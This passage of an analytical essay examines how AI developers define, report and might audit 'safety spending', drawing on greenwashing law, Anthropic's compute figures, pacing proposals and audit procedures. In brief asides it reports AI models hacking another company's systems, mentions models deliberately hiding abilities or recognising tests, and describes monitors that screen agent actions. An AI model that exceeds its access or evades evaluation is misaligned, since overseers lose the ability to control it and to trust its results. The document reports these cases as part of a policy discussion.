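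Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Fixler's allegations prompted the investigations of DWS, and without an insider the authorities might never have learned that analysts were ignoring the policy. The ASA relies less on insiders because it uses AI to search for suspect advertisements, and it expected to be scanning 50 million a year by the end of 2025. Such a search can find a word like "sustainable" in an advertisement, but it would not reveal that a company had included gas trading in its green spending total.

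The outcome also depends on who has to prove the case. British advertisers must hold evidence for their claims, and Nike lost because it could not support the meaning that consumers would take from its words. In the United States, customers who sued Apple over "carbon neutral" watches had to show that the claim was false or misleading. A federal court dismissed the case because they had not substantiated their argument that Apple retired too few carbon credits to offset the watches' emissions.

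### Do companies fall silent?

Strict enforcement could lead companies to stop talking about the environment, a response known as "greenhushing". This would be a loss if the claims they stopped making were true, because customers and investors could no longer identify the companies that had improved.

The evidence for greenhushing is thin. The ASA analysed more than 7 million online advertisements and found green claims in just 1% of them. RPC interprets this as a sign of a wider trend towards greenhushing, but a single measurement cannot show a decline, and many advertisements promote things for which an environmental claim would be irrelevant. About three-quarters of the green claims used broad or absolute terms such as "eco-friendly". This could be because careful advertisers stopped making green claims while careless ones continued, or because advertisers have always preferred vague language.

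In the United States, companies may be keeping quiet because of political pressure rather than greenwashing enforcement. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) argues that a company is now more likely to be sued by opponents of ESG than over an exaggerated green claim. The most likely plaintiffs are activists and Republican state attorneys general who believe that ESG policies harm investors. This is one commentator's judgement.

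Shell responded to the ASA's ban by continuing to advertise its car chargers and adding the split of its capex, which the earlier campaign had left out. One company's reaction doesn't show how others would respond. Shell had a large brand to promote, and a smaller firm might have stopped making green claims. The ASA had at least shown advertisers how to continue, by ruling in 2023 that the missing information was the low-carbon share of the business.

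Compulsory reporting prevents silence more reliably. A company that must publish its Taxonomy figures cannot withdraw them to avoid a complaint. The EU has decided to exempt most companies from this duty, so many of them can choose between making voluntary claims, which carry legal risk, and making none.

American federal policy has moved away from supervising green claims. The SEC, for example, has stopped defending its climate disclosure rule. Some states are moving the other way. In California, products and packaging made after 4 October 2026 may carry certain recycling symbols only if they meet conditions such as a minimum recycling rate. Because the state has set this threshold, the authorities do not have to argue about what consumers think "recyclable" means.

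## Defining AI safety expenditure

Shell's green share of capex depended on which activities the company grouped together. AI developers have even less guidance, because no official list or manual defines AI safety expenditure (spending presented as reducing harm from AI systems). The nearest substitutes are one developer's own figure and researchers' proposal, written for a different purpose, for sorting computing jobs.

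### Anthropic's 6% estimate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI R&D in the week of 13–20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and evaluation tests as examples of what the company counted as safety work.

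The estimate is Anthropic's own. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted a job as capability work if it advanced safety and capability (how much a model can do) equally, and called its figures conservative for this reason. The rule is cautious about evenly balanced jobs, but someone still has to decide which jobs those are. A team that thinks its experiment is 60% about safety could presumably count the whole cost as safety spending, while an outsider might put the safety share at 40%.

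A single week is a short sample, and the safety share can change just because total compute use does. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a normal week, 6 of them for safety. If a large training run ends and the company uses only 60 units the next week, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% even though safety work still uses 6 units.

Anthropic also reported that safety accounted for 12% of the compute used for research that AI systems carried out themselves. This figure has a smaller denominator than the 6% figure, so the two are not the ends of a range. For example, if AI-run research used a quarter of all R&D compute, safety would have accounted for 4% of the remaining compute.

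Within six weeks, two outlets had described these figures differently. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figures were for safety research and were shares of R&D compute, not total compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave 12% as the share of R&D compute used by AI-run research, a measure unrelated to safety. Soni and Infobae both describe the 12% as a safety share.

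Compute is a convenient unit for a company that already logs its computing jobs, but it gives little weight to research that relies mainly on people. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, according to Infobae. A company could therefore devote a low share of its compute to safety but a much higher share of its staff time.

Outsiders can't easily estimate how much AI labs spend on safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted publications instead, collecting 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He used an AI model to classify each publication as safety work or not, based on its title. The safety share of publications had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI.

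Readers soon pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke's count seems to have missed. One reader also objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the denominator omits most of what it should contain. Finke acknowledged that the method counts every publication equally, whether it took a week or a year. Because of these flaws, the trends provide very little information about spending.

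### Sorting safety from capabilities research

Some researchers want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to make their models more capable, an idea known as "pacing". Such a limit requires a definition of capabilities research, and that definition would also determine where safety research ends.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log its computing jobs and use a mix of AI and human reviewers to classify them. A job would count as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are conducting experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these.

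Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's. An interpretability experiment that is mostly about safety but also makes training slightly more efficient would probably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule and as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's.

They illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
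| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Idle machines | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |

Non-capabilities R&D is 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%, of this company's R&D compute. The match with Anthropic's estimate means little, because the company is invented and the categories differ. The example does show how Ghaffary's change of denominator affects the result, since the same work is about 6% of R&D compute but only 4% of all compute.

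Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set two conditions for a definition of capabilities activities. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies redescribe their work to avoid the limit, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets these conditions would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety.

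The pacing definition errs on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities work, so that capabilities work does not escape it. This also suits a safety spending claim, because a company has a motive to overstate its safety share, and this kind of error would understate it instead. The two purposes differ in other respects, so a spending claim should not use the pacing definition unchanged.

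Work outside the capabilities category is not necessarily safety work. Westover and Sheffield also consider leaving out "narrow product development", which might include redesigning an app. If the imaginary company spent half of its non-capabilities R&D on such work, its safety share would be 2% of all compute, not 4%.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but a spending claim has to include them. Fifty interpretability researchers may use few chips and still cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

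Small classification errors also matter much more for a safety share than for a limit on capabilities compute. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard, and they refer to "any" positive effect on capabilities in one place and to "minimal" and "significant" effects in others. They argue that the exact line is not very important as long as companies cannot use exempt compute to make large capability gains. But suppose the imaginary company reclassifies jobs using 2% of its compute from capabilities R&D to non-capabilities R&D. The capabilities figure falls from 64% to 62%, which hardly affects a limit. The non-capabilities figure rises from 4% to 6%, which the company could advertise as a 50% increase.

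### Borderline activities

A table of borderline cases like the one in the Frascati Manual could look like this for AI safety:

| Activity | Case for counting it | Case against | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | It seeks new knowledge about how to make models follow human intent, or how they work inside | The same knowledge can make models more capable | Include if the main purpose is to reduce harm |
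| New evaluation methods | A developer can't manage a danger it can't detect | Developers can also use better tests to improve their products | Include while the method is still uncertain |
| Routine pre-release tests | They can stop a dangerous release | They apply existing methods, and their cost depends on the number of releases | Exclude from research; report as operations |
| Post-training that also improves the product | It teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests | The company needs most of it to have a product to sell | Split; include only the additional cost of safety |
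| Security | A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards | Every company protects its property | Exclude routine security from research; report as operations |
| Abuse monitoring | It can stop harm while it is happening | Its cost grows with the number of customers | Exclude from research; report as operations |
| Legally required work | A legal duty does not make a precaution less useful | The company has no choice about paying for it | Classify by activity and mark as compulsory |

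The Manual's rule about primary purpose can settle many mixed research cases. Suppose an interpretability team is looking for signs that a model deceives its users and discovers by chance why the model loses track of long documents. The project remains safety research because the team set out to reduce harm. If the company then starts a project to fix the fault, that project is product improvement. The rule's weakness is that the company describes the purpose itself, and "understanding model behaviour" could describe either project.

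Evaluation is easier to divide into research and routine testing by stage. A team that spends eight months designing a test for whether a model deliberately hides its abilities, without knowing if such a test is possible, is doing research. Once the test works, running it on each new model is routine, however important the result. If a later model learns to recognise the test and the team has to find a new approach, the work becomes research again, like the "feedback" R&D on the pump that leaked in the cold.

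There is a good argument for counting the routine tests as well. Companies learn from them when not to release a model, and a share limited to research gives companies no credit for testing properly. But the cost of testing is a poor measure of care, because a developer that releases ten models a year instead of five may spend twice as much on tests without making any one model safer.

Security protects the public as well as the developer, particularly when the threat comes from the developer's own models. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Spending to contain such a model is hard to describe as ordinary protection of property. But most security budgets also pay for door locks, staff passwords and fraud prevention, which any bank would need. A developer that wanted credit for security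 spending would have to separate containment from ordinary security, and it could count inventing a new containment method as research.

Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. At any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Soni, the company screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, so the screening clearly has an effect. But the company needs it because it has given so much work to AI agents. If it doubled the number of agents, its monitoring bill would probably rise too, and it could report higher safety spending even though the risk had increased.

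Legally required work overlaps with the other activities, because a law may require a routine test, a security measure or new research. Giving required work a separate row in the accounts would therefore risk counting the same cost twice. Marking the compulsory costs within each row would still be useful, since a company should not present them as voluntary.

### A developer with a $20 billion budget

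An imaginary developer spends $20 billion in a year, half of it on R&D. It rents all its computing power, so a large purchase of servers cannot distort the figures.

R&D could realistically account for half of an AI developer's spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion, or 42%, on R&D compute. If about a quarter of the company's spending outside compute also went to R&D, the total would be close to half. Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Published accounts from two other developers, covering parts of 2025, show that R&D compute made up 45% of expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai.

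Our developer has six kinds of spending that it might present as safety:

| Item | Amount | Part of R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $300 million | Yes |
| New evaluation methods | $100 million | Yes |
| Post-training that also improves the product | $600 million | Yes |
| Routine pre-release tests | $100 million | No |
| Security | $500 million | No |
| Abuse monitoring | $400 million | No |
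| **Total** | **$2 billion** | **$1 billion is R&D** |

A strict definition would include only the research and the new evaluation methods, which come to $400 million, or 4% of R&D. All six items together make up 10% of the developer's total spending. Both figures are correct if the developer states what each one covers.

The company could also divide all six items by its R&D spending and announce that it spends the equivalent of 20% of its R&D budget on safety. Readers would take this to mean that a fifth of its research is about safety. The figure is not a valid share, because half of the spending in the numerator is not R&D spending. A developer with a small research department and many customers could get a figure above 100%. If it spent $500 million on R&D and $600 million on security and monitoring, the figure would be 120%.

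The developer could also reach 10% by counting all its post-training as safety, which would put $1 billion of safety spending within its $10 billion of R&D. This matches the 10% for all six items only by coincidence, and it leaves out the security, monitoring and routine tests which that figure includes. Two companies that both claimed to spend "10% on safety" could therefore be describing quite different things.

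The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in money or compute. Suppose that $8 billion of the R&D budget pays for compute and $2 billion for staff and other costs, and that the $400 million for safety research includes $160 million for compute and $240 million for everything else. The strict safety share is then 2% of R&D compute, 12% of other R&D costs and 4% of total R&D spending. A company could make its safety share look six times as large by reporting non-compute costs instead of compute.

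None of these figures includes revenue that the developer gives up. If it delays a profitable model for three months to investigate a danger, the delay may be its most expensive safety decision of the year, but only the cost of the investigation is counted. A cautious company can therefore report the same share of spending on safety as a reckless one.

### The additional cost of safe post-training

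Post-training is the largest of the six items and the hardest to classify. After a model has learned from a huge collection of text, developers train it further to follow instructions, do useful tasks well and refuse dangerous requests. The same people and computing jobs often serve all three aims. Counting the whole $600 million as safety spending would therefore include work that improves the product, while counting none of it would omit the work on refusals.

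A middle course is to apply the OECD's additional-cost rule, which counts as R&D only the extra cost of a new type of power station over a conventional one. If the developer could have post-trained an equally useful model without any safety work for $480 million, the additional cost of safety is $120 million. Adding this to the $400 million of research raises the safety share of R&D from 4% to 5.2%.

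As with the power station, the result is very sensitive to the estimate. If the estimate were 10% lower, at $432 million, the additional cost would be $168 million and the safety share about 5.7%.

Adding up the costs that clearly belong to safety would be more reliable. The $120 million might be $70 million for people who write and grade examples of dangerous requests and $50 million for the compute to train on them. The developer could support these amounts with contracts and job logs. This method would probably miss some shared costs, but a slightly low figure harms readers' trust less than one based on an imaginary model.

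Choosing what to compare the model with is a deeper problem. Few businesses would buy a chatbot that explained how to make a bomb to anyone who asked, so even a company that cared only about profit would train its model to refuse. The OECD compares a product with the conventional one, and if every competitor already trains its models to refuse, the conventional model includes those refusals. The additional cost of ordinary refusal training would then be close to zero, and only measures beyond normal industry practice would count.

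A comparison with industry practice would make the rule demanding, and its results would change over time. A company that introduced a new safeguard could count its cost until competitors copied it, and would then lose credit for starting a good practice. A fixed comparison, such as a model with no refusal training, would avoid that, but it would let companies count more and more work that their customers would have insisted on anyway. Industry practice is the right comparison for claims about how much a company does beyond its commercial interest, while a fixed comparison is better for tracking one company's costs from year to year.

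### Research that also advances capabilities

A condition like the EU Taxonomy's "no significant harm" test could deny the safety label to research that reduces one danger while significantly speeding up the development of more powerful models. People who favour pacing AI development would see the speed-up as harm because it leaves less time to make the next models safe.

Dean and Larsen's rule is a very strict version of this test, since it excludes any project that has any positive effect on capabilities. It would be hard to exploit, but it could exclude some of the most important safety research. For instance, most of the compute for the automated researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build would surely have counted as capabilities work.

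A "significant harm" test would be more lenient but would need a threshold. Engineers can measure a power station's emissions in grams per kWh, but there is no comparable unit for how much an interpretability paper speeds up AI development. The effect might also appear years later, at a different company. The Taxonomy has a similar difficulty with technologies still in development.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that comes closer to a measurement. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The paper argues that safety research should pursue goals that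 are empirically separable from general capability gains.

Suppose a 10-point rise in general capability across existing models normally comes with an 8-point rise on a particular safety benchmark. A developer's new training method raises capability by 10 points and the safety score by 9. Only 1 of those 9 points is beyond what would be expected from the capability gain. If another method raises the safety score by 5 points and leaves capability unchanged, that smaller improvement is much better evidence of safety research.

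The correlation between a safety benchmark and general model capabilities is a useful check on what a company says it has achieved, but it is less useful for classifying the company's spending. It describes a benchmark across many models, not the purpose or cost of a project. A safety problem can be real and still become less serious as models improve, so a strong correlation does not prove that research on the problem was worthless. A failed project also has no improvement to measure, so if this test decided what counted, a developer would lose credit for its riskiest research, which would count as R&D under the Frascati Manual.

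A test based on how the developer uses the results would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to measure how much the research had accelerated AI development. The developer would classify a project by its purpose at the start, and stop counting further work on a method as safety spending once it began using that method to make its products more capable. The Frascati Manual treats pilot plants in much the same way.

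Some of the records needed for this test may already exist or could be created. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the code and data behind each R&D job, the other jobs it started, and whether the output of their models feeds into training. These logs would help trace a dataset from a safety project into the training of a commercial model. They would not capture ideas that researchers share in conversation, so the test would catch direct reuse but miss much indirect reuse.

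### One narrow figure or several tiers

A single narrow figure, such as the imaginary developer's 4%, would be the simplest way to report safety spending. It is hard to inflate because it leaves out security, monitoring and most product work, and readers could compare it across companies that used the same definition.

Because the strict share is so narrow, it could also give companies a bad incentive. If the developer moved $100 million from abuse monitoring to alignment research, its strict share would rise from 4% to 5%, while its customers might become less safe. A company that sells access to other developers' models may do little research of its own and still need excellent monitoring, but the strict share would leave out almost all of its safety work.

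The alternative is to report several tiers, each with its own denominator:

| Tier | Amount | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $400 million | R&D spending | 4% |
| Additional safety cost of post-training | $120 million | R&D spending | 1.2% |
| Safety operations: routine tests, security and monitoring | $1 billion | All spending | 5% |

With separate tiers, readers can ignore security if they think it should not count, or look at operations if they care mainly about misuse. Moving money from monitoring to research would show up as a rise in one tier and a fall in another. Some borderline cases would also matter less, because a disputed evaluation would move from one row to another instead of vanishing from the report.

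The main drawback is that companies and journalists will not quote all three rows. Siemens publishes an "alignment rate" well above its standard Taxonomy figure, and Anthropic's two percentages were mixed up even though the company had little to gain from it. The developer in our example would be tempted to add 4%, 1.2% and 5% and announce 10.2%, which is meaningless because the percentages have different denominators.

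On balance, the tiers are worth using if the narrow figure is always the headline and the company never adds the shares together. The information about operations is too important to leave out, and giving each tier a fixed name reduces the risk of confusion. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, with projects that used more compute more likely to be selected. Readers could then see what the label covered. A safety report could do the same, with the sample weighted by spending.

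The company should also publish the amounts, because a share can rise when its denominator falls. In a second example from Dean and Larsen, a company slows its development and cuts capabilities R&D from 66% to 20% of its compute, counting the customer use that feeds back into training. If non-capabilities R&D stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would rise from about 6% to 17% with no additional experiments. Anthropic likewise expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate to slow down.

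## Auditing an AI safety spending claim

A developer that published all three tiers would still have calculated them itself. Suppose the imaginary developer with the $20 billion budget claims that it spent $400 million on safety research last year, or 4% of its $10 billion R&D budget, and hires an independent practitioner to check. The practitioner would need accountants to follow the money and AI researchers to judge what the projects were for. A large company would probably hold the records for each step in these places:

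| Step | Main records | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition | Dated versions of the definition, with the board's approval | Company secretary |
| Reconcile the total | General ledger and computing invoices | Finance department |
| Sample projects | Project plans, results and job logs | Research managers |
| Test staff time and shared costs | Payroll, internal compute prices and job logs | Personnel and finance departments, and the team that runs the computing clusters |
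| Look for moved costs | Old and new organisation charts and cost codes | Personnel and finance departments |
| Publish the conclusion | Signed report and a list of the errors found | The practitioner and the board's audit committee |

### The definition and the total

The company should write its definition of AI safety spending before the year starts, because managers who write it afterwards can choose the wording that gives the highest total. The practitioner would ask for every dated version and check that the definition meets the assurance standards' test of suitable criteria. If the company widened the definition partway through the year, it should publish that year's figure under both versions.

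A company can define its own measure precisely even if no official standard exists. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how Anthropic calculates "Run-Rate Revenue", an estimate of yearly revenue at the current pace. Anthropic adds 13 times the usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times the monthly subscription fees. Anyone with the sales records could repeat the calculation, and a safety share needs an equally specific formula. The article also warns that Anthropic may report this figure through the end of October alongside accounts that stop at the end of September. A safety share based on one week would have the same problem, since no set of accounts matches that week.

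The practitioner then compares the $10 billion denominator with the R&D expense in the accounts and asks the company to explain any difference. This step would be difficult at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, and the site estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

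Anthropic's 6% safety share would come to about $356 million of that $5.93 billion. This estimate is rough because the 6% covers a single week in July, after the half-year had ended, and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may not be R&D. Anthropic also calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. The practitioner would need that method in writing, because moving costs from research to serving customers reduces the research total and so raises the safety share.

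### Projects, staff time and moved costs

Our developer's $400 million covers 80 projects, and the ten largest account for half of the money. The practitioner examines all ten, plus a random selection of the others totalling $50 million. For each project, AI researchers read the team's original plan and use the job logs to trace where the project's code and data went. They should also receive some projects that the company did not count as safety research, without being told which are which, because the company's label could influence their judgement.

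Suppose the practitioner finds that one of the large projects, costing $12 million, was an attempt to make training cheaper. In the random selection, projects worth $5 million also fail the definition. That $5 million is 10% of the amount selected, so the practitioner estimates that $20 million of the remaining $200 million is wrong. The likely total error is $32 million, or 8% of the claim, which is above the 5% limit the practitioner might use for a material error.

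The practitioner checks salaries next. The company counts 400 people as full-time safety researchers, at an average cost of $500,000. The practitioner compares this count with records kept for purposes other than the audit, such as calendars and logs of who changed which code. These show that 80 of the researchers spent a quarter of the year preparing a product launch. That is the work of 20 full-time employees, so the company has overstated its safety spending by $10 million.

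Compute needs a different test because the result depends on the price the company charges its own teams. Suppose it charges every team $3 an hour for any chip, but the safety researchers mostly get old chips that cost it $2 an hour. Their $160 million of compute would cost about $107 million at the lower price. Charging an average price is reasonable if the company discloses the method and uses it every year. But a company that switched to average pricing in the year of a pledge could, without running any more experiments, raise the compute part of its safety spending by half and the total by about 15%.

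The practitioner also looks for costs that moved into the safety category after the company made its claim. The research on relabelling in China was limited to company accounts, but a practitioner inside one company can follow individual teams. Suppose our developer announced its safety target and, a month later, its alignment division took over a team that cleans training data. The team costs $45 million a year and still does the same work.

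If that work doesn't meet the definition, the company must take it out of this year's figure. If it does, the company should have counted it last year too, and should restate that year's figure from $300 million to $345 million. In either case, the transfer is not an increase in safety research.

If the team's work doesn't qualify and the errors don't overlap, the claim falls to 400 − 32 − 10 − 45 = $313 million, or 3.1% of R&D. The company had planned to announce that its safety spending had risen by a third, but the real rise was about 4%, unless last year's figure contained similar errors.

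### What the published conclusion should cover

The company could correct its figure and receive a favourable conclusion on the $313 million. The practitioner should publish the definition, the level of assurance, the number of projects examined and how the company priced its compute. If the AI researchers disagreed about projects worth $25 million, the report should give that amount too, so readers know the share could be 2.9%.

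The report must also state what the practitioner did not examine. For example, it could say, "We checked how much the company spent on research that meets its definition, not whether the research succeeded or the company's models are safe." Without such a statement, the company could easily present the audit as a safety certificate.

### Redrafting the 20% pledge

OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have failed the first step of this audit. A CapEx plan is a better model because it comes with yearly reporting and restatement if the plan fails.

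Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity running on the day of its pledge, and "unit-year" means the work that one of those units can do in a year. Newer chips would count for more and older ones for less. The company could then make this pledge:

| Term | Redrafted pledge | Reading it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment research, under a published definition | Any safety work in the company counts |
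| Total | 80 unit-years, or one-fifth of the 100 units for four years | 20% means a fifth of a single year's output, or includes chips on order |
| Yearly amounts | 10, 20, 25 and 25 unit-years | Nearly all of the compute can arrive in the last year |
| Existing work | The 3 unit-years that this research already uses each year do not count | The company can meet the pledge partly with work it was already doing |
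| Approval | The board approves the plan and any later change | Managers can reassign the compute every quarter |
| Reporting | Each year, the planned amount, the amount delivered and its share of current capacity, all independently checked | Nobody can judge progress for four years |
| Failure | The company restates its published share and explains the shortfall | The company can abandon the plan without correcting its claim |

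Suppose the research team received 2 unit-years in the first year, roughly the share that the New Yorker reported for OpenAI's team. The first annual report would show 2 delivered out of 10 planned. If the company then disbanded the team and delivered nothing more, it would have to replace "20%" with "0.5%", because 2 unit-years is 0.5% of the four-year total capacity of 400. The public would learn of the shortfall after one year, without any employee having to risk their shares to reveal it.

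The report would also show the effect of growth. If the company's capacity doubled every year, the promised amounts would be 10% of current capacity in the first two years, about 6% in the third and 3% in the fourth. The company would still be keeping its promise, but the report would make clear that this doesn't mean a fifth of its total capacity.

A fixed schedule could make the company waste compute if the researchers need less than expected. The board should therefore be able to change the plan, as long as the annual report shows the original amounts next to the new ones and gives the reason for the change. The company could still give a vague technical excuse, as thyssenkrupp's extension showed. People could also honestly disagree about which projects count as superintelligence alignment under the redraft, so the company would still need the project sample.

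A more recent pledge, though not one about safety research, has a similar gap. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public good, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund would receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline but promised to announce the thresholds in the coming months. The first increase would come at a value of $1.5 trillion if the baseline were $1 trillion, but at $3 trillion if it were $2 trillion. The board's discretion is a larger weakness, because the company could pass every threshold and transfer no more shares without breaking the pledge.

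### US securities law and Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law prohibits materially misleading investors on any subject, including spending. Global Witness relied on this when it complained about Shell's capex. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in penalties between them. Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI to analyse its clients' data when choosing investments. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

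Both cases concerned what the companies did rather than what they spent. A false safety share could mislead investors in the same way, but the SEC would have to show that the share mattered to them. That should be easier to show when a company presents safety as a reason to invest in it. The main gap is that companies have no general duty to publish a safety share.

Anthropic, for instance, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before its first public sale of shares. The filing includes the prospectus, which informs investors about the business and its risks. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty concerns how directors make decisions and sets no minimum for safety spending.

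The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. An investor could not check the claim, because "resource-intensive" could describe 2% of the budget or 20%.

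In the public version, Anthropic said it tried to reduce the risks of advanced AI but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Such warnings make it hard for investors to argue later that the company promised a result, but they would not excuse a false figure for money already spent.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. This is one reader's interpretation, but it is plausible that companies have an incentive to do this, since some investors may see safety spending as money that could have gone into products. A company could therefore understate its safety spending in a prospectus, and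 might overstate it on its recruitment pages, so an auditor should compare the two.

Before shares go on sale, SEC staff can ask a company to substantiate claims about its business, as National Law Review notes. If Anthropic added the share of its spending that goes to safety to its prospectus, the staff could ask how it had calculated the figure. This offers some protection, but it is not an audit, and the prospectus cover states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

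### Consumer law, California's SB 53 and the White House accord

US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims to customers, which can include claims about spending. The hard part is showing that the claim would affect a customer's choice. A hospital might choose a chatbot because its developer says it spends 20% of its budget on safety, but someone using the free version to plan a holiday probably would not care. "We put safety first" would be even harder to challenge because it gives no amount.

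California's SB 53 applies to the largest AI developers. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 regulates conduct and does not specify how much companies must spend.

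It could still affect spending claims in two ways. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might include false claims about the resources a company devotes to reducing that risk. It also makes the commitments in a developer's framework legally binding. If our company put its schedule of 10, 20, 25 and 25 unit-years in the framework, California could penalise it for missing a year's target. But including the schedule would be voluntary, and the company's lawyers would probably advise against it.

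The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, only 0.25% of our developer's claimed spending on safety research. The protection for employees may matter more. California staff can report a suspected breach of SB 53, or of any other state or federal law, to a government agency or a responsible manager, and their employer may not retaliate. The sources who told Fortune about OpenAI's compute might not have been protected, because they spoke to a journalist. But an employee who knew that a published safety share was false could now take the evidence to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the California law in most respects.

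The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating resources. Companies that sign it agree to give their risk management teams appropriate resources and their model evaluators adequate compute, staff and engineering support. Kodama and Chen expected the European Commission to start enforcing these standards in August 2026. "Adequate" doesn't specify an amount, but a regulator could ask whether evaluators' requests for compute were refused. OpenAI's refusals of "flex" compute would be the kind of evidence a regulator could look for, although the code covers evaluation and risk management rather than alignment research in general.

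The White House accord of September 2026 covers only conduct. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment after meeting President Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls for monitoring what their models can do and whether they are aligned, give the staff responsible enough authority, accept independent audits, and have a board-level committee review reports on the controls.

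None of this requires the companies to disclose or audit a safety budget. The government announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. The board committees could help with a spending audit, because they would already receive reports on safety controls and could ask for the budget at the same meeting.

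### Objections to the audit

An audit of a developer's job logs need not show competitors what it plans to build next. The practitioner would read the logs under a duty of confidentiality, just as the company's financial auditors read its contracts, and would publish only totals and general descriptions. A safety spending total would reveal much less than the figures Anthropic has already disclosed to sell its shares, which include about $161.2 billion in rent for equipment leased from Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware. Project descriptions are riskier, since an account of how a company tests for deception could help someone train a model to pass the test. For such a project, the practitioner could publish only its purpose and cost.

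**Cost.** If ten people each spend 1,000 hours on the audit at $400 an hour, it will cost $4 million, which is 1% of the safety research claimed and 0.02% of our developer's total budget. Daily timesheets could be a larger burden on researchers, but the company can avoid most of that work by sampling and by using existing job logs and calendars. A start-up with 20 employees could not afford such an audit, so any compulsory system should exempt small companies. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would be a reasonable starting point.

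Few people understand both accounting and frontier AI research, but an audit can split the work between accountants and AI researchers. Accountants can check the ledger, payroll and compute prices, so researchers are needed only to judge the projects. If two researchers each spent two days on every project, a sample of 30 projects would take 120 working days in total, and six researchers could finish it in four weeks.

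Their independence is a harder problem. Many suitable researchers have worked for an AI company or hope to, and the organisations that employ the rest are already busy testing models. If the companies that signed the White House accord all hire outside auditors, they will compete for the same people. Universities could provide some reviewers, and a central fund could pay them, as in the Gujarat experiment. Until there are enough reviewers, a practitioner could check the accounts every year and a full project sample every second year.

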